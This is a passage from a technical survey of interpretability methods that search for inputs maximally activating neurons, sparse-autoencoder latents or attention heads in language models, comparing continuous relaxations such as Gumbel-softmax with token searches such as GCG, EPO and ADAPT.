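where each $r_{iv}$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, picking the token with the largest noisy weight is the same as drawing a token at random with probabilities $p_{iv}$. The temperature controls how concentrated the blend is. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and leave out the noise. A temperature of 1 doesn't change them, 0.5 gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and 0.1 gives 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. The search begins at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, which researchers call annealing. It can therefore try out blends before it has to settle on one token per position.

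Annealing also saturates the softmax, which weakens the gradient, as happens with attention weights. With two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the gradient of either weight with respect to its own logit is 0.105 at a temperature of 1 but about 0.00000002 at 0.1. It is therefore hard for a token that falls behind early to catch up. The noise sometimes gives it the larger weight, but the gradient is then usually just as small, because the other token's weight is close to 0. *GSQ* (2026), which applies Gumbel-softmax to compressing the weights of language models, proves that the gradient shrinks exponentially as a blend approaches a single choice. In its experiments, the logits tended to stall as the temperature fell, and the final choices could be effectively random.

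### Gumbel-softmax on two small networks

Poerner and colleagues tested the four relaxations on two recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Neither had attention heads. Both learned from 566,435 photo captions, one to predict the next word and the other to predict visual features of the photograph. The researchers picked 160 neurons at random from the layer that produces these predictions, along with groups of neurons from the hidden layer, and compared the snapped results with the best phrases in a corpus.

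Free embeddings ended up far from real words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one. Free embeddings, free weights and softmax weights were not competitive with corpus search. Gumbel-softmax produced higher activations than corpus search in both networks and both layers ($p < 0.001$ in every comparison). In the paper's seven printed examples, its activations are 16% to 43% higher. The misspelt words in the examples below come from the networks' vocabulary.

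| Neuron | Best phrase in the corpus | Activation | Gumbel-softmax result | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual network, neuron 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.4 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.5 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.3 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.5 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.5 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.3 |

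The optimised phrases separate things that always occur together in captions. The best corpus phrase for the pizza neuron contains "a" and "and", but the optimised one has only content words, so the visual network seems to ignore function words. For "umbrella", the optimised phrase keeps "under an", which suggests that the network predicting words uses grammar. The "race" neuron responds to motorcycles as well as horses, which its best corpus phrase did not show.

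### Unreliable results on BERT

Two years later, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried Gumbel-softmax on BERT, a much more complex model. They started with one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, kept BERT's special tokens fixed, and optimised anything from one word to the whole sentence. Because the starting sentence already activated the neuron strongly and the search could change it freely, they expected to find a sentence that activated the neuron more.

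Optimising token embeddings as continuous vectors sometimes raised a neuron's activation. In one run it rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence became gibberish. Other runs ended below the starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but still failed for some neurons.

Bäuerle and Wexler then looked for the cause in runs that changed one word, where they could test every token in the vocabulary. In one sentence, "hands" activated the neuron most, but it had a very low weight partway through annealing, and the search never returned to it. The search ended with a choice between three word pieces, "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. Annealing favours tokens only for what they contribute to a blend, so it can miss the token that works best by itself.

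Their second explanation is that only one token may produce high activation. In another sentence, "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not, and none of those shown was among the thirty most activating words. The gradient is then little help until the search is very close to "for".

The same procedure worked comparatively well on a different task. The researchers recorded a whole layer's activations on a sentence, then started from random words and searched for an input that reproduced those activations. Early layers were easier to match than late ones. In some layers, the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues", so it recovered the meaning but not the exact word. This target is probably easier than a single neuron because it specifies hundreds of numbers at every position, and because the researchers know that real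 text can produce them.

### The gap between optimised vectors and words

Baeumel and colleagues took the opposite approach with BERT and optimised free weights over the vocabulary. They argued that Gumbel-softmax can't find the best input if that input lies between words or outside the region words occupy. Each of their inputs had one position to optimise, between two fixed special tokens. They optimised inputs for 924 neurons, a random 10% from each of the 12 layers, and ran 5,000 steps per neuron. They also tested every word in the vocabulary.

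On average, the optimised vector activated its neuron at 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best word. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential. The optimised vectors were 1.29 times as long as those of the best words, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of neurons, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most.

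Baeumel and colleagues favour the interpretation that words do not capture most of what a neuron encodes, and they caution against using words to explain single neurons. Information in neural networks is known to be spread over many neurons, so a single neuron need not correspond to any word.

They also consider that the search may instead have left the region where the model operates. Vectors there would be like the unregularised images that strongly activate an image classifier without resembling anything. When they plotted the optimised vectors and the word embeddings together, the two occupied separate areas.

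Simple geometry supports this second reading. Suppose a unit computes only $w \cdot x$. The best input of a given length points along $w$, and a word of that length reaches a share of the maximum equal to its cosine similarity with $w$. If 30,522 words pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest similarity would typically be about 0.15, so the best word would reach only about 15% of the maximum even though the unit has no hidden content. BERT's embeddings are not random directions and its neurons are not this simple, but a large gap between the best word and the maximum is by itself weak evidence that a neuron responds to something words don't capture. A similarity of 0.124 to the nearest word is also no higher than random directions would typically give.

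The 3% figure also compares the optimised vectors with words on their own. A neuron in a later layer may respond to a combination of words in a sentence, so the best single word may activate it much less than ordinary text can.

In a further experiment, Baeumel and colleagues selected a group of neurons for each of 100 words. Each group contained the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word. They then optimised an input to maximise the group's average activation.

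| Neurons in the group | Activation, optimised vector | Activation, target word | Similarity to the target word | Target word is the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.94 | 1.07 | 0.008 | 0% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.87 | 0.085 | 48% |
| 250 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.207 | 67% |
| 450 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.266 | 65% |

With 250 neurons, the search usually led back to the word that defined the group, and the gap in activation was less than twofold. The paper suggests that BERT encodes a word in roughly 250 to 450 neurons. But the result also fits the second reading, because there are fewer ways to raise the average activation of many neurons with an unnatural vector. Similarly, in the reconstruction experiment, a more detailed target was easier to match with real words.

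### Relaxations on newer language models

Recent work on feature visualisation has mostly moved away from relaxations. Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, all of which search over real tokens. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that activate chosen latents, describes relaxations as early attempts that partly succeeded on smaller models.

An undated research page, *Language Model Features*, optimised free embeddings for single neurons in Llama models. Neuron 2000 in the first layer gave "called" repeated five times, and larger Llama models gave the same word. An untrained Llama with random weights gave it too, so the result can't show anything the model had learned. Neurons 0, 1 and 2 gave the first three entries in Llama's vocabulary, in order, all of them special tokens. This suggests that the answers came from the step that converted vectors back to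 tokens. The page also reports running all 50,257 one-token inputs through GPT-2 small, which took about two seconds. For the first four neurons of the first layer, the best tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", while gradient descent on the embedding had produced "for", "im", "G" and "$".

Most other evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looked for inputs that imitate a steering vector, a direction added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The one Akar used made the model answer in German. Akar appended 20 free vectors to each of 30 prompts and optimised them until the activations in four layers were close to those the steering vector would produce. With these vectors, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 97% of prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 93%. A search over real tokens with the same target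 reached 53% and 80% respectively. When Akar replaced each free vector with the nearest token, neither model gave any German answers.

Similar failures occur with soft prompts, which are vectors that researchers optimise to make a model better at a task. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) suggests that this happens because soft prompts are likely to lie far from every token embedding, and because models are trained only on real tokens and so may behave very irregularly in the space between tokens.

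Snapping works much better when the target came from real text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed 10-token prompts from vectors in the last layer of GPT-2 small. They optimised one free embedding at a time, ranked real tokens by their distance from it, and ran these tokens through the model until one reproduced the recorded vector. This recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5% when they tested up to 10,000 and doubled the number of optimisation steps.

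The correct token was usually near the top of the list, but 10,000 tokens are a fifth of the vocabulary. At some positions, the free embedding closely reproduced the recorded vector but still led to the wrong token. In a direct comparison, an earlier method that tests a real token at every optimisation step recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that distance alone is a poor way to choose a token because the model is nonlinear, so the token nearest to the optimised vector may not produce the most similar activations. The paper's method runs several nearby tokens through the model and keeps the best. A researcher maximising a neuron or head could do the same, but would have no known answer to show when the search has succeeded.

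In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested softmax weights on a harder version of the task, in which they knew only the model's output logits. Their method, SODA, starts from an even blend of the whole vocabulary. After each step, it shrinks the logits that define the blend slightly towards zero and checks whether the current top tokens reproduce the output. It restarts parts of the search at regular intervals. On a 33-million-parameter model, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs that were 1 to 10 tokens long. Gradient descent on free embeddings recovered 24.6%, and gradient-ranked token swaps recovered 11.8%.

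The softmax alone did not produce the improvement. Without the shrinking, the restarts and a change to the optimiser, Skapars and colleagues recovered 23.4%, about the same as with free embeddings. Removing only the shrinking reduced the result to 20.0%, perhaps because shrinking the logits keeps the blend from settling on one token too soon. Results also depend heavily on input length. On Qwen-2.5-3B, SODA recovered 99.6% of two-token inputs, 42.4% of five-token inputs and no ten-token inputs.

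These studies show that relaxations can still be useful on language models, but mainly for finding an input that is known to exist. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the softmax relaxation to search for a description of a feature instead of an input. It optimises a distribution over tokens so that the resulting label, such as "animal", helps a language model predict where the feature activates.

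### How blending could mislead a search on an attention head

None of these studies optimised a continuous input for a single attention head of a language model. The effects below follow from the arithmetic of a head and are not experimental results.

Queries and keys are linear functions of the vectors a head reads. Without normalisation, the query of a blended token in the first layer would therefore be the weighted average of the original tokens' queries. Its score with a fixed key would be the same weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. Normalisation removes this limit by rescaling the blend to the usual length.

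If two token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them. An even blend of the two, rescaled to length 1, has a similarity of 1, so as a query it matches a key in that direction better than either token does. If the blend scores 6 with this key and 5 with another, the first key gets 73% of the attention split between them. Replacing the blend with either token lowers the first score to 4.24. If the other score stays at 5, the first key's share falls to 32%.

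A blended query can also match many keys at once, which a real token would not normally do. Suppose a duplicate-token head compares tokens by their embeddings, and four unrelated tokens precede the query. An even blend of all four, rescaled to length 1, has a similarity of 0.5 with each, while a real token has a similarity of 1 with its own copy and 0 with the others. The blend's scores add up to twice the real token's, so a search that maximises their sum would select the blend. A search that maximises the attention weight on one key would not benefit from matching all four, because the four keys share a fixed total of attention.

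Duplicate-token and induction heads depend on a clear distinction between repeated and new tokens, which free vectors and blends also remove. One position might hold 55% "cat" and 45% "dog", and a later one 45% "cat" and 55% "dog". If the two token embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the blends have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the head treats them as near-copies. Picking the token with the largest weight at each position gives "cat" and then "dog", whose similarity is 0, so the match is lost.

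Experiments on blended inputs suggest that such effects would be strongest in early layers. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 32-billion-parameter models blends of likely next tokens during reasoning. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers. In later layers the heavier token increasingly dominated, and the final prediction was usually almost the same as for that token alone. However, *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can give a vector between two tokens a meaning distinct from both. A head in a later layer may therefore receive input that mostly reflects one token, or input that neither token would produce. Neither study chose its blends to activate a particular head, as activation maximisation would.

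Blending can also affect later layers by shortening the input vector. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in missing text, and mixed the embedding of a placeholder token in equal parts with a blend of the embeddings of likely words. The placeholder embedding and the blend were almost at right angles, and their mixture was shorter than both at 99.4% of positions. Normalisation corrects the length of the vector that a head reads, but in models that normalise only a copy of the residual stream, the vector in the stream itself stays short. What earlier layers add then influences later heads more than it would with a real token.

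A researcher could limit these effects by optimising only the query or only the key position as a continuous vector and using real tokens everywhere else. The snapped prompt also needs its own forward pass, because only that pass measures the head's activation on real text. Testing several likely tokens at each position may recover some of the activation lost in snapping. In the "cat" and "dog" example, changing either token to match the other would restore the head's attention.

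## How does a search over real tokens find a maximising prompt?

A token search uses only real tokens throughout, so it needs no final conversion to tokens, which could lose the activation. It usually improves the prompt by replacing one token at a time. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 12-token prompt has 603,072 possible single-token swaps, and testing them all would mean running the model that many times at every step. Most methods therefore use the gradient to guess which swaps are worth testing, and run the model on a few dozen of them.

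### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current token at position $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the target $F$ with respect to that embedding. Replacing the token with another one, $v$, whose embedding is $w_v$, changes the target by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx (w_v - e_i) \cdot g_i,$$

the new embedding minus the old, times the gradient. The estimate would be exact if $F$ were a linear function of the embedding.

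Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this kind of estimate to find small spelling changes that mislead a text classifier. They took the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector and subtracted the old character's entry from the new character's. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes the estimate with token embeddings, as above. The two forms agree because the one-hot gradient's entry for token $v$ is $w_v \cdot g_i$.

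This method is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every possible swap at every position. According to *AutoPrompt* (2020), ranking the whole vocabulary at one position takes roughly as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. *AutoPrompt* ranks tokens by $w_v \cdot g_i$ alone. Leaving out $e_i \cdot g_i$ doesn't change the order because it is the same for every candidate at that position. The old embedding matters only when comparing swaps at different positions.

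A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, one for "plural" and one for "animal", and a neuron responds to plural animals by computing $F = 4 \times \text{plural} \times \text{animal}$. The current token is "tables", with embedding $(1, 0)$, so the activation is 0. The gradient there is $(0, 4)$, so making the token more animal-like would increase the activation, while changing how plural it is would have no effect.

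| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "saddles" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "dogs" | (0.7, 0.7) | 2.80 | 1.96 |
| "dog" | (0, 1) | 4.00 | 0 |

The estimate is roughly correct for "saddles", whose embedding is near that of "tables". But it ranks "dog" first, even though "dog" doesn't activate the neuron at all. This happens because the gradient at "tables" contains no information about what happens when the token stops being plural.

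*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reduces this problem by averaging the estimate over several random tokens at the position, on the grounds that first-order estimates get worse with distance. In the example, the gradient at "dog" is $(4, 0)$, and averaging it with the gradient at "tables" gives $(2, 2)$. With this average as $g$, the scores $w_v \cdot g$ are 2.8 for "dogs" and 2 for each of the other tokens, so "dogs" ranks first.

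### Greedy coordinate gradient

The more common remedy is to use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an optimiser that came from research on adversarial prompts, works this way. The loop, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) and Cardoso and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Start with any prompt of the chosen length.
2. Compute the gradient and list the $k$ most promising replacements at each position.
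3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest value of the target.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the example, "dog" and "dogs" would both be on the shortlist, and step 4 would select "dogs" if the random sampling had picked it. A poor estimate therefore wastes some tests, but it can't by itself make the search accept a bad swap. It does more harm if it keeps a good token off the shortlist.

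GCG maximises only the target. Cardoso and colleagues describe its typical output as a jumble of languages, scripts, punctuation and pieces of words.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to look for prompts that people can read. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), subtracts a penalty for unlikely text from the target. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the objective is

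$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} H\!\left(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\right).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, $m(t_{\le i})$ is a language model's prediction after the first $i$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.91. A lower average over the prompt means more fluent text. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

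The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours fluency over activation. For one neuron, EPO found a prompt ending in "so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and a mostly gibberish prompt with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The gibberish prompt has the higher objective at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one has the higher objective at $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 against 2.00). The order changes at a weight of about 0.6 for this pair, but the useful range varies between targets, and Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance.

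EPO therefore optimises for several weights at once. In their experiments it kept a population of eight prompts, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10. Every prompt had 12 tokens and started out random. Each of the 300 steps went as follows:

1. Compute the activation and cross-entropy of all eight prompts, and the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty.
2. List the 512 tokens with the best gradients at each position of each prompt.
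3. Make 32 children of each prompt, replacing one token at a random position with one from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 children, and for each weight keep the child with the highest objective.

The same child may win for several weights. Forcing the eight winners to be different made the results substantially worse. With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, the procedure is GCG.

A search that changes one token at a time easily gets stuck at a local maximum, where no single swap improves the objective but a combination of swaps would. This often happens when an important word consists of two tokens, because replacing either one alone leaves half a word. To escape, EPO restarts every 30 steps. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that is best at that weight, and discards the other seven. The results are worse at first, but within ten steps they are usually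 better than before at every level of fluency.

A run produces a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more strongly activating. These four prompts are from one frontier, for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 |
| HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un | 4.95 | 4.44 |
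| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.46 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 9.59 |

All four prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un". The neuron may respond to these words, or the prompts may share them because each restart keeps only one prompt, from which all later ones descend. Thompson and colleagues checked which tokens mattered by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the activation fell. A layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

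They also maximised the logit of a chosen next token, measured against the most likely alternative. The search often just repeated the chosen token, so they rejected every prompt that contained it. For "dog", one of the more fluent results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your".

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, starting from different random prompts. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if", as well as to the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations of these phrases, such as "ie example, if", produced some of the stronger activations, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. A corpus would rarely contain such a combination.

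The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples. A researcher who ran EPO once and found a prompt that reached only 2.4 could therefore have missed the neuron's main pattern.

Prompts that strongly activated a neuron didn't always reveal its function. For one neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that produced a higher activation than the best passage from the Pile, which reached 4.6. The prompts contained words for components such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending", but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

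### Moving to sparse autoencoder latents

A different team applied EPO to SAE latents later in 2024, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the prompts as moderately interpretable.

*ContextBench* turned this into a standard test. Its original set has 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and a later version adds latents from a Llama model for a total of 205. The researchers chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether the activation falls on one token or spreads over a passage.

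They also introduced two variants of EPO that use a second model to make the prompts more fluent. Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist sends GPT-4o only the current prompts and their activations, without a description of the latent, and adds the rewritten prompts to the population. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest. It then uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, to rewrite the other tokens.

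For each latent, the researchers ran EPO three times for 150 steps, starting from web text of up to 36 tokens. They divided each activation by the latent's highest activation in a corpus. For the main comparison, they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that is predictable because it repeats itself. The table covers the original 102 latents.

| Method | Mean activation relative to corpus | Latents with a prompt in the range | Beats corpus passages |
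|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 69% |
| Corpus passages | 0.85 | 99 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 | 17% |

All three versions of EPO found prompts with far higher activations than the corpus passages or GPT-4o's prompts, even though GPT-4o had a description of the latent and its top passages. The variants did only slightly better than plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of latents (confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%). The averages may be unreliable, because at least one corpus passage has a relative activation of 35, while dividing by the highest corpus activation should keep every passage at 1 or below. The win percentages are more reliable because they compare methods on the same latent.

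Some optimised prompts showed that a latent's existing description was inaccurate. One latent's top corpus passages were about recent celebrities, but EPO found prompts about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its automatically written description was of something else and misled GPT-4o.

### ADAPT

In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues presented ADAPT, which they designed to address two weaknesses of GCG. GCG depends heavily on its starting prompt, and it misses many good token replacements.

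ADAPT begins with a beam search instead of a random prompt. The search starts from single tokens, extends each prompt with likely next tokens under the language model, keeps the 30 prompts that activate the latent most, and repeats. It needs no gradient. The search also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts, because ADAPT measures the latent at the last position. If the search only added tokens at the end, then for a latent that responds to "foo" it would add "foo" over and over and never improve the words before it. ADAPT runs three such searches in parallel and keeps their results in separate groups.

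The main loop then runs for 25 steps on prompts of up to 10 tokens. At each step, ADAPT uses either the gradient-ranked swap from GCG or a replacement drawn from the language model's predictions for that position, with equal probability. The model's predictions favour tokens that fit the preceding text. The best prompts in each group always advance to the next round, and the remaining places go to the prompts that improved most on their group's previous best. This prevents variations on one early success from taking over the population. A fluency penalty starts close to zero and increases during the search.

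Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. The fourth method, BEAST, is a beam search that adds tokens only at the end of the prompt. They compared raw activations and ignored fluency. For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of latents on which each method reached the higher activation.

| Methods compared | First method higher | Second method higher |
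|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of latents ($p < 10^{-28}$), and on average it matched or exceeded every other method in all six layers. Among the older methods, GCG was best in early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining a beam search with gradient-ranked swaps works better than either alone.

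GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, but EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in *ContextBench*. The fluency limits in *ContextBench* explain part of the difference, since they excluded most of GCG's prompts. The number of prompts probably matters more. In *ContextBench*, GCG optimised one prompt at a time and EPO optimised eight. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six independent prompts and reported the best, while EPO's six prompts were all on one frontier and so tended to be similar. They also ran EPO for 50 steps, compared with 300 in the original experiments.

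Which method does better also depends on the target. When *ContextBench* optimised a latent's average activation over the whole prompt instead of its highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the fluency limits. Neither comparison therefore shows which method is better in general.

### How informative is the gradient ranking?

To test the shortlist, Cardoso and colleagues replayed GCG's best and worst runs on each of 50 latents. At every step, they made 64 candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and another 64 by sampling from the language model's predictions. They recorded the gradient rank of each candidate that raised the activation.

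Shortlisted tokens were almost equally likely to raise the activation whatever their rank. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the ranking occasionally helps find an exceptionally good swap, even though most of its order is noise.

The gradient shortlist misses some useful tokens. Among candidates from the model's predictions, many that raised the activation had middling gradient ranks, and some were at the very bottom. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to consistently rank too low. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, more of the improvements had good ranks than bad ones. The gradient is therefore useful for narrowing about 256,000 tokens down to a thousand, but helps little in choosing among that thousand.

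The random choices in GCG also have a large effect. On 50 mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from one prompt written by a language model and three times from one prompt of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the latent's highest corpus activation. The written prompt did better than the random one in 62% of comparisons. Starting from a written prompt therefore helps, but several runs are still necessary, as they were for the "example" neuron.

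### Does fluency make prompts easier to interpret?

Thompson and colleagues added the fluency penalty to keep prompts readable. *ContextBench* also favours fluent prompts because they should be more likely to represent a general pattern. Cross-entropy seems a reasonable measure of fluency. When five people rated 80 texts from another *ContextBench* task, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this measure.

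Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency is worth pursuing for latents. They first tested whether a fluency penalty could help the search by steering it away from poor local maxima. When they added the penalty to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, higher weights led to lower activations.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then scored the readability of prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus passages). Each latent had one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and one from ADAPT, shown in random order. The penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts with higher activation than the best corpus passage were nearly always interpretable, even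 when ungrammatical.

This is good evidence that a stronger prompt helps more than a more fluent one. But the raters could see an explanation of each latent and its top corpus passages, so they only had to judge whether a prompt contained a pattern they already knew. Discovering the pattern from the prompt alone is harder, and fluency might help more with that, but the experiment didn't test it. ADAPT also applies a fluency penalty late in the search, so its higher ratings don't show that a penalty is useless.

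The value of a fluency penalty may also depend on the type of target. If a latent has a single meaning, one telling word in a jumbled prompt can be enough to recognise it. A polysemantic neuron can reach a high activation through an unnatural combination of unrelated triggers, which a fluency penalty makes less likely. Fluency also serves a second purpose, finding out how a part of the model behaves on text it might actually encounter. EPO's frontier lets a researcher compare prompts at several levels of fluency without deciding in advance which purpose matters more.

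A fluent prompt can still be uninformative. One *ContextBench* task asked for a sentence that would change the next word of a story. EPO put the desired word into the sentence in 8 of 20 cases that the researchers inspected. EPO-Assist, whose sentences were more fluent, did so in 2 of 20.

### Cost and yield compared with dataset search

A dataset search takes a lot of compute however few targets it covers, but one pass over the corpus can record the top passages for thousands of neurons or latents. A token search has to start again for each target. Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds per EPO run on Pythia-12B with one graphics processor. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. At that speed, one run for each of the 16,384 latents in an autoencoder would take about 15 days.

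Token counts give a rough comparison of the computation needed for EPO and for a dataset search. An EPO run tests 76,800 children of 12 tokens each, or about 0.92 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues compared the "example" neuron's prompts with the top passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. With one run per neuron, EPO processes fewer tokens than a single search of that text for up to about 540 neurons. With 60 runs per neuron, the limit falls to nine. These counts leave out EPO's backward passes, which took up most of the running time in *ContextBench*, so the real limits may be considerably lower.

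Both methods become more productive with more computing time, but they find different prompts. For the "example" neuron, EPO's prompts at a cross-entropy of 4 produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than corpus passages of similar fluency did. EPO did less well in a broader test, in which Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that aligned with them. EPO beat a search of 100 million tokens when any prompt was allowed, but the corpus passages were slightly better when the cross-entropy had to be below 6.

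Token search has a clearer advantage when the corpus is unlikely to contain the right text. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. To stop the search from maximising one latent and ignoring the other, they combined the activations $f_1$ and $f_2$ as

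$$\left(f_1^{0.1} + f_2^{0.1}\right)^{10}.$$

Two activations of 4 give 4,096, while activations of 8 and 0 give 8. The method failed on some pairs of latents, apparently because the two needed different tokens at the same position.

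## Does token search work when the target is an attention head?

No published study appears to have used token search to find what a single attention head responds to. Thompson and colleagues maximised neurons, next-token logits and directions in the residual stream, while *ContextBench* and Cardoso and colleagues maximised SAE latents. Cardoso and colleagues mention that adversarial prompts can work partly by hijacking attention, but these prompts are meant to change the model's output, not to explain a head.

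Token search algorithms can in principle target attention heads. EPO requires a target that is differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors, and a head's scores, attention weights and output all are. Until someone runs the experiment, we can only reason from the definitions about how well the search would work.

### The nearest evidence

Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so the residual stream directions that Thompson and colleagues maximised depended partly on heads. EPO raised alignment with random directions at all seven layers they tested, though less in the middle layers. The team that applied EPO to SAE latents in 2024 found prompts for a latent that responds to one token repeated several times, and the repetition was obvious even in the more fluent prompts. So token search can find prompts with the matching tokens a target requires, at least when the target is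 a latent.

A target halfway between a latent and a head is also available. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the weighted sums of values from all the heads in a layer, placed side by side. If $z_k$ is the sum from head $k$, a latent's value before the activation function is, apart from a constant,

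$$f^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_k \cdot z_k,$$

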